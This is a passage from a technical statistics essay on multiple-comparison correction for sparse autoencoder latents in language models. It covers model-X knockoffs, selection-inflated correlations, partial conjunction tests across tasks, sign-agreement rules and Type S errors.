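The researcher can make the family smaller by removing latents before testing, as long as the rule for removing them doesn't use the outcome. For example, the rule could drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 questions. Dropping latents whose activity looks similar on right and wrong answers would not be valid, because it tests every latent against the outcome and then leaves the ones that fail out of the correction.

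### Knockoffs

BH tests each latent on its own. If two latents are both active on medical vocabulary and only one of them carries information about errors, both will correlate with the outcome, and reporting both is correct. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) presents Model-X knockoffs, a method for testing the narrower hypothesis that a variable adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome once all the other variables are known. The method controls the FDR for this hypothesis without computing conventional p-values. Enkhbayar applied it to SAE latents.

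The method gives every latent a decoy column, called its knockoff. Swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real latents carry. Building the knockoffs without looking at the outcome satisfies the second condition.

The first condition is easy to meet if the activations are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The researcher chooses a diagonal matrix $S$ and samples knockoffs so that the latents and knockoffs together have the covariance

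$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - S \\ \Sigma - S & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}$$

A knockoff then has the same covariance with every other latent as the original does. Its covariance with its own original is lower than the original's variance by the corresponding entry of $S$. Larger entries make the knockoff easier to distinguish from the original, which gives the method more power, but they must be small enough that the matrix above is still a valid covariance matrix.

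Next, the researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from the latents and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The statistic for latent $j$ is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A large positive $W_j$ suggests that the latent adds something that its decoy could not. If the latent adds nothing, then swapping it with its knockoff changes the sign of $W_j$ but not the probabilities, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of statistics below $-t$ is therefore a cautious estimate of how many useless latents are above $t$. The method selects every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where

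$$\tau = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\}$$

and $t$ ranges over the observed sizes of the statistics. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a search with $q = 0.1$ selects either at least ten latents or none.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the residual stream at layer 3. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from the SST-2 film reviews was positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and ran the method with a target FDR of 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula gives that threshold only if at most 11 latents had statistics of −0.158 or below, so the estimated number of false positives is at most 12.

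### What the 129 latents show

When we do not reject a null hypothesis, Hemerik writes, "we simply do not make a claim at all". Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents he examined carry information about sentiment, but his further conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The 383 unselected latents may include some whose effects are too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences. They may also include latents that track sentiment well but duplicate each other, because the method tests only what each latent adds to the rest.

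The 25% also applies only to the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the SAE's latents. The filter didn't use the labels, so it doesn't undermine the error control within the 512, but it probably left out many rare and specific latents. A latent active only on the word "masterpiece" could be an excellent sign of a positive review but have a low average activation.

A more serious problem is that the construction above treats SAE activations as normal, although they are zero on many sentences and positive on the rest. The latent with the third-highest statistic, number 26371, was active on only 5% of sentences. Its knockoff contains normally distributed noise and is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two columns would be easy to notice. Enkhbayar also had to estimate the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 latents. Hemerik warns that the FDR may substantially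 exceed its target when a large covariance matrix is estimated. Candès and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which the method still worked when the distribution was only estimated, so the error here may be small. Enkhbayar states in his abstract that the guarantee depends on this normal approximation, but claims in his list of contributions that it needs no assumption of normality.

It would be fairly easy to check how much this matters by generating artificial labels from the real activations of 50 chosen latents, running the whole procedure and counting how many of the other 462 latents it selects. Enkhbayar reports no such check, but does report that 332 of the 512 statistics were positive. If the latents were useless and the knockoffs valid, about half would be positive. Many latents with real information would produce this imbalance, but so might poor knockoffs that score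 lower than their originals too often.

Two other figures in the paper provide little independent support for the selection. Enkhbayar reports that the average statistic of the selected latents is 5.40 times the average absolute value of the unselected ones, and he treats ratios above 2 or 3 as meaningful. But he selected the latents for having high statistics. If we draw 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and select the top quarter, the same ratio is about 2 with no signal. The second figure is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, which he measured on the same sentences he used to train the classifier. The paper also describes this classifier inconsistently, as using only the selected latents in one passage and all 512 latents together with their knockoffs in another.

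Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative statistics (the lowest is −0.445) as a sign that those latents are actively misleading. This seems to be a mistake, because useless latents should have negative statistics half the time, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors. He suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the guarantee, if it holds, limits the average share of false discoveries over repeated searches. For a single list, it implies only that there is at most a 20% chance that half or more of the discoveries are false.

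### Why the reported correlations are too large

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false positives, but it does not remove the inflation that Bennett and colleagues warned about in correlations selected for being high. Suppose a latent's true correlation with wrong answers is 0.08. Across samples of 2,000 questions, its measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.022. To pass Bonferroni in a search of 32,768 latents, the measured correlation has to reach 0.107, which happens about 11% of the time. When it does, it averages 0.118, nearly 50% above the true value. A latent with a true correlation of 0.15 would pass about 97% of the time, and its measured correlation would be almost unbiased. The inflation therefore mostly affects latents near the cut-off, and a stricter correction makes it worse for any latent that only just passes.

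In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 brain imaging articles that reported correlations between brain activity and measures such as personality. More than half said they had picked out voxels whose correlations exceeded a threshold and then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. The associations could still be real, but selecting voxels this way was bound to inflate the published correlations.

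The usual remedy is to split the data, selecting latents on 1,000 of the questions and measuring their correlations on the other 1,000. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new estimates are not inflated. The latent with a true correlation of 0.08 would average 0.08 on the second set, even in searches where it had reached 0.12 on the first.

Splitting reduces the chance of finding weak associations because each half has fewer questions. Applying the full Bonferroni correction to the first half would raise the required correlation to 0.151, and the 0.08 latent would pass only about 1% of the time. It is better to be lenient in the first half and strict in the second. If the researcher keeps the top 100 latents from the first half and corrects for 100 tests in the second, this latent passes both stages about 6% of the time, assuming nearly all the others are null. That is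 about half the 11% she would get from a single test on all 2,000 questions. If new questions are easy to collect, she could avoid this loss by using the full dataset to decide which latents to report and the new questions to measure their correlations.

Rewordings of the same question should all go in the same half of the dataset. If they are split, a latent's chance correlation in the first half will probably reappear in the second. If the researcher uses results from the second half to make a decision, such as changing how she summarises activations, that half becomes part of the search, and she needs new questions to measure the correlations fairly.

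## What does it take to show that a component matters in every task?

The corrections so far apply to a search within one task. The researcher in the imaginary study has three tasks, so she could test whether a latent correlates with wrong answers on average over the tasks, in at least one task, or in at least $u$ of the $n$ tasks. Researchers who write that a component tracks errors "across tasks" usually mean all, or at least most, of the tasks. The most common ways of combining data from several tasks don't test that claim.

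### Pooled data and combined p-values

The simplest approach is to pool all 6,000 questions and compute one correlation per latent, but this measures an average across tasks. A latent with a correlation of 0.15 in trivia and zero in the other two tasks would have a pooled correlation of about 0.05, if the tasks are otherwise similar. With 6,000 questions, that gives a p-value of about 0.0001, even though the latent matters in only one task.

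Pooling can even produce a correlation that exists in none of the tasks. Suppose the model gets 50% of the biomedical questions wrong but only 20% of the others, and a latent for medical vocabulary averages half a standard deviation higher on the biomedical questions. Even if the latent is uncorrelated with errors within each task, its pooled correlation with wrong answers will be about 0.07, which is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. Subtracting each task's mean from both the latent's activations and the error labels before pooling avoids this, but the result is still an average across tasks.

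Fisher's method combines the p-values from separate tasks instead of the data. It computes

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and compares $X$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. This is valid if the tasks' p-values are independent. The null hypothesis is that the latent is a null component in every task, so a small combined p-value is evidence that it matters in at least one. One extreme result is enough. If the p-values are $10^{-10}$, 0.3 and 0.8, the combined p-value is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$.

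In *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension*, Bogomolov and Heller (2012) simulated two genetic studies, each testing almost 900,000 genetic variants for a link to a disease, then combined the p-values with Fisher's method and applied BH. The procedure reported 393 variants on average. Only 6% of these had no association in either study, so the procedure was adequate for finding variants associated with the disease in at least one study. But 78% lacked an association in one or both studies, so a researcher who read the list as replicated findings would have been wrong about most of it.

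### The partial conjunction p-value

In *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, Benjamini and Heller (2008) developed the partial conjunction test, the standard test for an association in at least $u$ of $n$ tasks. Its null hypothesis is that the component matters in fewer than $u$ tasks.

In the strictest case, $u = n$, the null hypothesis is that the latent is a null component in at least one task. If this is true, the largest of the $n$ p-values can be at or below a cut-off $t$ only if the p-value from that task is too, which has probability at most $t$. The largest p-value is therefore a valid p-value for the claim that the latent matters in every task.

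For a smaller $u$, the null hypothesis implies that the latent is a null component in at least $n-u+1$ tasks. Write $p_{(u)}$ for the $u$-th smallest p-value. If $p_{(u)}$ is at or below $t$, then at most $n-u$ of the p-values are above $t$. That isn't enough to cover all the null tasks, so at least one null task must have a p-value at or below $t$. Each null task has at most a probability $t$ of this, and adding the probabilities gives at most $(n-u+1)t$. So we can use

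$$p^{u/n} = (n-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

which is the Bonferroni form of the partial conjunction p-value. It equals the largest p-value when $u = n$. The researcher computes it for each of the 32,768 latents and applies BH to the results, as she would for one task. The table shows the calculation for three latents with invented p-values.

| Latent | Trivia | Biomedicine | Web search | At least one task (Fisher) | At least two tasks | All three tasks |
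|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.3 | 0.8 | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 11 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.4 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.4 |
| 12 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |

Latent 12 has the strongest evidence of mattering in all three tasks, even though latent 11 has a smaller p-value for each of the other two claims. A partial conjunction test with $u = 2$ doesn't identify which two tasks the latent matters in.

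A more powerful form for $u < n$ applies Fisher's method to the $n-u+1$ largest p-values, which is valid if the tasks are independent. Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009), in *Selective inference in complex research*, did this for ten genetic regions that researchers had linked to type 2 diabetes using four groups of patients. Fisher's method on all four groups gave the IGF2BP2 region a p-value of $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$, about 2,000 times smaller than the p-value for CDKAL1. But most of the evidence for IGF2BP2 came from one group. For the claim that the association holds in at least two groups, its p-value was $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$, and CDKAL1 had the stronger evidence, at $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

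It's often unclear which $u$ to choose. Benjamini and colleagues suggest first applying BH to the ordinary Fisher p-values. If $R$ of the $m$ components pass, the researcher tests each of them for $u = 2$, $u = 3$ and so on at the fixed level $Rq/m$, where $q$ is the target FDR, and stops at the first failure. The last $u$ that passed is a lower bound on the number of tasks in which the component matters. If the components are independent, the expected share of reported components whose bound is too high is at most $q$. In the diabetes data, eight regions passed the first step, so the level was $10^{-6}$. One region had a bound of three groups, three had a bound of two (including CDKAL1), and four had a bound of one (including IGF2BP2).

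Interpretability researchers sometimes make a similar distinction without a statistical test. *Sharing Matters* (2024) sorts the neurons of BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual language model, by whether an input activates them in all, some or only one of several languages. Zeroing the neurons active in all languages lowered accuracy the most, while zeroing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. This is some evidence that the neurons active in all languages matter more, but without a test we don't know how many neurons would change category on new inputs.

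### Why intersecting two corrected lists fails

If we run BH on each task separately and keep only the latents that appear on every list, the FDR of the overlap can be far higher than 5%, even when each list has an FDR of 5%.

Suppose task B has widespread associations and BH reports 6,554 latents. The p-value cut-off in B is then 6,554/32,768 × 0.05, or 0.01. In task A, 1,005 latents matter, and only five of these also matter in B. Assume that all the real associations pass. Each of the 1,000 latents that matter only in A has a 1% chance of passing in B, so about ten will. These ten false positives make almost no difference to B's list of 6,554. But when the researcher intersects the two lists, she keeps these ten along with the five latents that matter in both tasks, so two thirds of her "shared" latents are false.

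The true figure is higher, because latents that matter only in B can also pass in A by chance. There are about 6,280 of these. BH selects about 1,060 latents in A, so the p-value cut-off there is about 0.0016, and about ten of the B-only latents pass. The intersection then contains five real latents and about twenty false ones, although the FDR of each list is below 5%.

The problem is that BH sets its cut-off from the number of discoveries in one task. A cut-off of 0.01 is reasonable for a list of 6,554 latents, but the researcher is applying it to the 1,000 latents already on the other task's list. Even if she lowered the target FDR to 1% for both tasks, about four false latents would remain alongside the five real ones.

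Bogomolov and Heller show that the false discovery rate (FDR) among findings that appear in both studies can approach 100%. If every hypothesis has a real effect in exactly one of the two studies, and those effects are very strong, all the shared findings are false, and lowering the level for each study doesn't solve this. They also simulated a milder case, in which 80% of the hypotheses had no effect in either study, 10% had an effect only in the first, and 10% only in the second. The FDR of the shared findings still reached 0.4, at a nominal level of 0.05.

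Intersecting the lists of latents that pass Bonferroni correction in each task is safe, because the Bonferroni cut-off doesn't depend on how many latents pass. Keeping the latents with p-values below 0.0000015 in both tasks is the same as applying Bonferroni to each latent's larger p-value.

Applying BH to each latent's largest p-value also solves the problem in the example. BH would report the five shared latents and nothing else only if each had a p-value of at most 5/32,768 × 0.05, or 0.0000076, in both tasks. On average, about 0.06 one-task latents would meet that threshold.

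### Why the largest-p test is conservative

This approach misses many real shared components. If a latent is null in all three tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance that all three p-values are at or below 0.01 is 0.01³, or one in a million. BH allows for a chance of one in a hundred. Most latents in a typical search are probably null in every task, so BH greatly overestimates how many of these null latents will pass and sets a stricter cut-off than necessary.

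But the test has to allow for a much worse case, which *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (Liang, Zhang and Janson, 2024) calls the least favourable null. For $u = n$, this is a latent with infinitely strong associations in all tasks but one. Its largest p-value always comes from the null task, and is at or below 0.01 exactly 1% of the time. Real associations are not infinitely strong, so standard partial conjunction tests are always conservative to some extent, and they lose the most power when the real signals are weak.

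The loss of power is especially severe when a component must show an association in every task. Tran and Leung (2025), in *A Covariate-Adaptive Test for Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, simulated four studies in which every component had a real effect. BH had disproportionately low power when an effect was required in all four studies ($u = 4$), compared with smaller values of $u$. Tran and Leung also point out that requiring an effect in every study is the most natural choice for a researcher.

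### Methods that regain power

Several newer methods try to detect more shared components while still controlling the FDR. They mostly do this by accounting for how few components are promising.

The two-stage method of Bogomolov and Heller starts by selecting $R_1$ latents using task A alone, for example with BH at level $q_1$. It then finds the largest number $r$ such that exactly $r$ of the selected latents satisfy both of these conditions:

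$$p_A \le \frac{r\,q_1}{m}, \qquad p_B \le \frac{r\,(q-q_1)}{R_1}$$

Because $r$ counts only latents that pass in both tasks, thousands of discoveries in B alone can't loosen the cut-offs. In the example above, with $q = 0.05$ and $q_1 = 0.025$, the first stage would select about 1,030 latents. To be reported, the five shared latents would then need p-values of at most 0.0000038 in A and 0.00012 in B. Compared with BH on the largest p-values, this is twice as strict in A but 16 times as lenient in B. The researcher should either decide which task comes first before she sees the results, or run the procedure in both directions, with half the error rate for each, and combine the two lists.

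In the genetic simulation, this symmetric version found about 78 replicated variants on average, while BH on the largest p-values found about 29. Only about 1% of the variants the symmetric version reported were false. The proof that it controls the FDR requires the variants to be independent in the first study, but Bogomolov and Heller give stricter cut-offs that allow for dependence.

Another option is CoFilter, which Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues propose in *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses*. It drops every component whose partial conjunction p-value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, divides the remaining p-values by $\tau$ and applies BH to those. It works well when most components are null in every task, because their p-values rarely fall below the threshold. In the two-task example, a threshold of 0.01 would leave about 80 of the 32,768 latents. Dividing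 by 0.01 makes each p-value 100 times larger, but there are about 400 times fewer tests. The cut-off on the original p-values for reporting five latents therefore rises about fourfold, from 0.0000076 to 0.00003.

Liang and colleagues found that filtering can have less power than plain BH on standard partial conjunction p-values when relatively few components are null in every task. This may matter for language models, because many latents could track errors in one task but not in the others. Liang and colleagues' method instead corrects the test for each component by comparing the weaker results with what we would expect given the stronger ones, which makes the p-value close to uniform under every version of the null hypothesis. They report the largest gains for weak signals. The method assumes that the tasks are independent and that the test statistics are roughly normal, so rarely active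 latents would be a poor fit.

ParFilter, a method by Tran and Leung, divides the studies into groups and uses the results from one group to filter components in another. It can also use covariates, which are extra information about each component, to give more weight to the promising ones. Tran and Leung applied it to three mouse studies of 6,587 genes in one part of the thymus, using the genes' behaviour in another part as the covariate. For an SAE, a natural covariate would be each latent's correlation with wrong answers in a fourth task that the researcher doesn't plan to make claims about.

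None of these methods is clearly the best. In *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging*, Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus (2026) compared CoFilter, another filtering method called AdaFilter, and the lower-bound procedure of Benjamini and colleagues as ways to find how many people showed activity in each part of the brain. In their simulations, the lower-bound procedure tended to do best for high values of $u$, and CoFilter did well for low values. On real brain scans, CoFilter did best for intermediate values. Only the lower-bound procedure guarantees error control when the researcher tries every value of $u$, while the filtering methods require her to fix $u$ in advance. For a claim about all three tasks, I expect most researchers will find the largest p-value good enough as a starting point, because it is easy to compute and explain.

 

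### Tasks that share a model or prompts

All three tasks in the imaginary study use the same model, but their p-values are still independent if the questions are separate samples. The latent is fixed, so luck in the choice of trivia questions has no effect on luck in the choice of biomedical ones. Sharing a model does limit the conclusion, because agreement over three tasks is evidence about only that model.

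Overlapping prompts are a more serious problem. Suppose two tasks have 2,000 questions each and share half of them. A null latent's chance correlations in the two tasks will then be correlated with each other at about 0.5. The probability that such a latent passes in both tasks at a cut-off of 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. Among 32,768 null latents, about 32 would pass in both tasks, compared with about three if the tasks shared no questions. Near-duplicate questions have a similar effect. So does running the same questions under two different instructions, if the model tends to get the same ones wrong under both.

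The largest p-value and, for smaller $u$, the Bonferroni form remain valid here because their derivations don't assume that the tasks are independent, whereas Fisher's method does. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, proves that applying BH to the Bonferroni-form p-values controls the FDR under any dependence between tasks, as long as the p-values of different components are positively dependent in the sense that BH usually requires. Latents may violate that condition, as they may in a single task.

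Most of the more powerful methods no longer guarantee error control when tasks are dependent. Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, simulated five studies of 10,000 genetic variants and looked for variants with effects in at least two studies. AdaFilter, CoFilter and ParFilter all exceeded the target FDR of 0.2 when the correlation between studies was moderate or large. The Bonferroni form and e-Filter, the method the paper introduces, both stayed below the target, and e-Filter had nearly 20% more power.

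e-Filter replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Expected values add up in the same way whether or not the quantities are independent, and the average of several e-values is therefore always an e-value. This makes them convenient when the researcher doesn't know how her tasks depend on each other. When she can identify the overlap, it is simpler to assign each shared question to one task and delete it from the others.

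### How many questions each task needs

Suppose a latent has a true correlation of 0.1 with wrong answers in every task, and the cut-off is 0.00001, which is about what BH would use if it reported seven latents. The number of questions needed in one task is approximately

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{z_{\text{cut}} + z_{\text{power}}}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

where $\operatorname{artanh} r$ is almost equal to $r$ for small correlations. A two-sided cut-off of 0.00001 corresponds to $z_{\text{cut}} = 4.42$, and an 80% chance of passing corresponds to $z_{\text{power}} = 0.84$. This gives about 2,750 questions.

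With 2,750 questions in each of three independent tasks, the latent has an 80% chance of passing in each task but only a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of passing in all three. Raising the chance of passing in all three to 80% requires a 92.8% chance in each, which takes about 3,400 questions per task, or over 10,000 in total.

These figures assume that the correlation is equally strong in every task. If it varies, the weakest correlation has the most effect on how many questions are needed. A task with a correlation of 0.06 needs about 7,700 questions for 80% power. Correlations can vary because tasks differ in difficulty, since the same standardised difference in means gives a lower correlation on an easier task. For example, a latent with a correlation of 0.1 on a task where the model gets half the questions wrong would have a correlation of about 0.044 on a task where it gets 5% wrong. The easier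 task would then need about 14,500 questions for the same power.

In the imaginary study, which has 2,000 questions per task, a latent with a true correlation of 0.1 with errors in all three tasks would pass in any one task about 53% of the time and in all three about 15% of the time. About 75% of the time, it would pass in one or two tasks and fail in the rest. A researcher who sorted latents by where they passed would then usually describe it as specific to some of the tasks, although it is equally related to errors in all of them. Requiring a pass in two of the three tasks would help a lot, since the latent would meet that requirement about 45% of the time at the same cut-off.

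A failure in one task may only reflect low power, so the estimated correlation matters as well as the p-value. Suppose a latent passes in trivia and biomedicine with correlations near 0.1, but fails in web search with a correlation of 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for web search runs from about 0.03 to 0.11, so the latent may well be just as strongly related to errors there. If the estimate were zero, the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.04, which would be reasonable evidence that the association is weaker in web search.

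Before calling a latent task-specific, the researcher should directly test whether its correlations differ between tasks. With 2,000 questions per task, two correlations have to differ by about 0.06 to be significantly different at the 0.05 level, and by more if she compares many latents. She should run this test on new questions, because selection inflates the correlations in the tasks where the latent passed and so exaggerates the difference.

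## How much does agreement in sign add?

A two-sided p-value ignores direction. A latent could be more active on wrong answers in trivia and less active on them in biomedicine, and if both correlations were strong, its largest p-value would still be small. Few researchers would call that latent a shared indicator of error. A same-sign rule excludes such cases by requiring a component's association with the outcome to have the same direction in every task. The rule will rarely exclude a latent that really has the same association in every task, but passing it is fairly weak evidence of such an association.

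### How often null components agree

A null component's correlation is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Whatever its sign in the first task, each further independent task matches that sign half the time. Across $K$ tasks, all the signs therefore agree with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^K = 2^{1-K}$$

With three tasks, the chance that a null latent has the same sign on all of them is a quarter, so 8,192 of 32,768 null latents would agree. With ten tasks, 64 would. The researcher would need 21 tasks before agreement in sign could pass a Bonferroni correction by itself.

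Suppose 1% of latents really track errors with the same sign in all three tasks, and the rest are null. Even if every real latent agrees in sign, only about 4% of the latents that agree will be real.

Chance agreement is more common if the tasks share questions. If 1,000 of each task's 2,000 questions are common to all three tasks, a null latent has the same sign in all three half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is also more common for latents that are rarely active. If a latent is active on only one question per task and the model gets 5% of questions wrong, that question will usually be one the model got right, which makes the correlation negative. The latent then has the same sign in all three tasks about 86% of the time.

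### Combining sign with significance

Suppose a latent must have a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and the same sign in every task. If every latent is null, about 82 meet the p-value requirement in two tasks, and 41 of these also agree in sign. With three tasks, about four meet the p-value requirement, and one of these also agrees in sign.

These small numbers make the combined rule look stricter than it is. Suppose 1,000 latents matter in trivia and biomedicine with the same sign but are null in web search. Assuming they all pass in the first two tasks, about 50 will have p < 0.05 in web search by chance, and about 25 of those will have the matching sign. If the final list also includes 50 latents that matter in all three tasks, a third of it is false positives. For latents that are null in only one task, the same-sign rule only halves the false positives, however many tasks there are, so it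 doesn't replace a partial conjunction test.

### A directional test

The partial conjunction test can include the sign requirement. For each task $k$, the researcher computes two one-sided p-values. The first, $p_k^+$, is small if the correlation is clearly positive, and the second, $p_k^-$, is small if it is clearly negative. She takes the largest p-value for each direction, keeps the smaller of the two results and doubles it, because she has tried two directions:

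$$p = 2\min\left\{\max_k p_k^+,\; \max_k p_k^-\right\}$$

The table applies this to two latents with invented $z$ statistics.

| Latent | $z$ in trivia, biomedicine and web search | Largest p for positive | Largest p for negative | Directional p | Largest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 | 0.014 | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 14 | 3.0, 2.5, −2.2 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.028 |

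The two latents have the same largest two-sided p-value, but only latent 13 has any evidence of a consistent direction. For latent 13, the directional p-value equals its largest two-sided p-value. So with the doubling, the test is the same as the largest-p test plus the same-sign rule.

The doubling is often unnecessary. *Directional Replicability* (Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss, 2025) proves that testing for effects of one sign in at least $r$ of $n$ independent studies does not require it, provided that $r$ is greater than $(n+1)/2$ and the p-values are combined by the Bonferroni method. This includes $r = n$. Suppose a latent is null in web search. It is most likely to pass as positive if its correlations in the other two tasks are strongly positive, but then it has almost no chance of passing as negative. The sum of the two error probabilities therefore never exceeds the cut-off.

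For small $r$ the argument fails, because a component can be close to passing in both directions. Suppose the claim is that at least two effects out of 20 studies share a sign. A component with one strong positive effect, one strong negative effect and 18 null effects needs only one chance result among the null effects, in either direction, to pass. By the formula in Djordjilović and colleagues' paper, this happens about 17% of the time at a nominal level of 10%. They also show that the doubling can be dropped for two studies out of three, a case their main theorem doesn't cover. A claim about two of three tasks still allows the third to have the opposite sign.

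Dropping the doubling is also valid only if the tasks are independent. In the extreme case where all three tasks use the same questions, a null latent gets the same $z$ each time, so its total probability of passing, as positive or negative, is twice what was intended. If the tasks overlap, it's safer to double.

Without the doubling, agreement in sign halves the p-value. If BH reported five of 32,768 latents, each would need a correlation of about 0.097 in its weakest task, compared with 0.100 under the largest two-sided p-value. The directional test is useful mainly because it supports a more precise claim. Djordjilović and colleagues show that the researcher can read the shared sign off the data afterwards without further correction.

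The undoubled value is a valid p-value, so she can apply BH to it under the usual conditions. For the filtering methods that regain power, the existing approach runs the whole procedure once for each direction at half the error rate and combines the two lists. Djordjilović and colleagues leave open whether the halving is necessary.

### Sign errors

So far, a false positive has meant a component with a correlation of exactly zero. Many latents may instead have tiny nonzero correlations, and for those it makes more sense to ask whether the researcher has the sign right. Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S Error Rates for Classical and Bayesian Single and Multiple Comparison Procedures*, define a Type S (sign) error as a confident claim that a difference is positive when it is negative, or the reverse. They find that up to 50% of confident claims can have the wrong sign under classical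 methods. The error rate is highest when the true effect is close to zero, because a significant result is then almost equally likely in either direction.

A latent with a true correlation of 0.01, tested on 2,000 questions, is significant at the 0.05 level about 7% of the time, and about 11% of those significant results have the wrong sign. If the latent has the same true correlation in three tasks and is significant with the same sign in all of them, that sign has only about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. A stricter p-value cut-off of 0.00001 also reduces sign errors, to about 1.6% of the significant results in a single task. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, sign errors are probably a smaller concern than correlations that are real but too small to matter.

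Opinions differ on how useful the concept of Type S error is. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends ordinary significance tests as a way to learn the direction of an effect, since researchers often don't know it in advance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that he doesn't typically use these calculations as a method but values them for explaining what goes wrong when researchers select significant results. The Type S error rate is also difficult to apply because it depends on the true effect, which the researcher doesn't know.

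The local false sign rate, which Matthew Stephens proposed in 2017, gets around this by estimating the distribution of true effects from all the components together. For a component with true correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\text{lfsr} = \min\{P(\rho \ge 0 \mid \text{data}),\; P(\rho \le 0 \mid \text{data})\}$$

or the probability of being wrong if we state the more likely sign. Suppose that, given the data, a latent has a 92% probability of a positive correlation, 3% of a negative one and 5% of exactly zero. Its local false sign rate is 8%, because zero counts as an error too. If it has the same rate in three independent tasks, the probability that at least one of the three correlations isn't positive is about 22%. The researcher could rank latents by this probability instead of a p-value.

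Such probabilities are only as accurate as the assumed distribution of effects. Gelman and Tuerlinckx find that claims based on 95% Bayesian intervals have the wrong sign at most 2.5% of the time. But in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) stresses that this calibration holds only on average over the prior distribution used in the analysis. A flat prior, which treats huge and small correlations as equally likely, brings back the overconfidence about signs.

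### What a reversed sign can mean

If a latent has a clearly positive correlation in one task and a clearly negative one in another, the first thing to check is how each dataset codes the outcome. One may use 1 for a wrong answer while the other uses 1 for a right one. This mismatch reverses the sign of every latent's correlation in one of the tasks, so the correlations in the two tasks will tend to have opposite signs across the whole SAE.

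A confounder can also affect error in opposite directions on two tasks. Long trivia questions might be harder because they combine several facts, while long search queries might be easier because they give more context. A latent that is active on long inputs would then correlate positively with error in trivia and negatively in web search. Both correlations should shrink if we compare inputs of similar length.

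The correlation between error and a latent that marks a topic can change sign from one dataset to another, even if the latent and the model behave the same way in both, because it also depends on the other questions in each dataset. Suppose the model gets 45% of questions with common medical terms wrong in both trivia and biomedicine. If it gets 28% of the other trivia questions wrong, a latent for those terms correlates positively with error in trivia. If the other biomedical questions are about obscure research findings and it gets 60% of them wrong, the same latent correlates negatively with error in biomedicine.

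The remaining possibility is that the latent has a different role in the two tasks. For example, a latent that makes the model more likely to answer "I don't know" would cause errors on ordinary questions but correct answers on unanswerable ones. The natural test is to change the latent's activation, since the sign of a correlation doesn't reliably indicate the sign of an effect. Guo and colleagues used a linear readout of each latent to predict how the model's output would change when they switched the latent off. Among latents with a nonzero effect, the predicted sign was right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Reversing the readout's predictions wouldn't necessarily make them good, because the readout used only the final token and so predicted no change for latents that were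 active only earlier. This probably explains some of the failures.

For principal components, a reversed sign may mean nothing, because the software can arbitrarily return either a direction or its reverse. Suppose a researcher computes the first principal component separately in three tasks, and each one tracks errors in the same way. If the signs are effectively random, all three will agree only a quarter of the time. The researcher therefore has to fix the sign by a rule that doesn't use the outcome. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, for example, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) oriented a direction that tracked a model's remaining money in gambling games so that positive values meant more money. A latent doesn't have this problem, because its activation is either zero or positive and the encoder is the same in every task.

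### Agreement in size

The same-sign rule treats correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 as agreeing, and 0.04 and −0.005 as disagreeing, although the second pair is much closer together. A random-effects model, which is common in medical meta-analysis, measures agreement in size instead. It assumes that the true correlations in different tasks vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. After the transformation $y_k = \operatorname{artanh}(r_k)$, each estimate has a sampling variance of about $1/(n_k - 3)$, and so

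$$y_k \sim N\!\left(\mu,\; \tau^2 + \frac{1}{n_k-3}\right)$$

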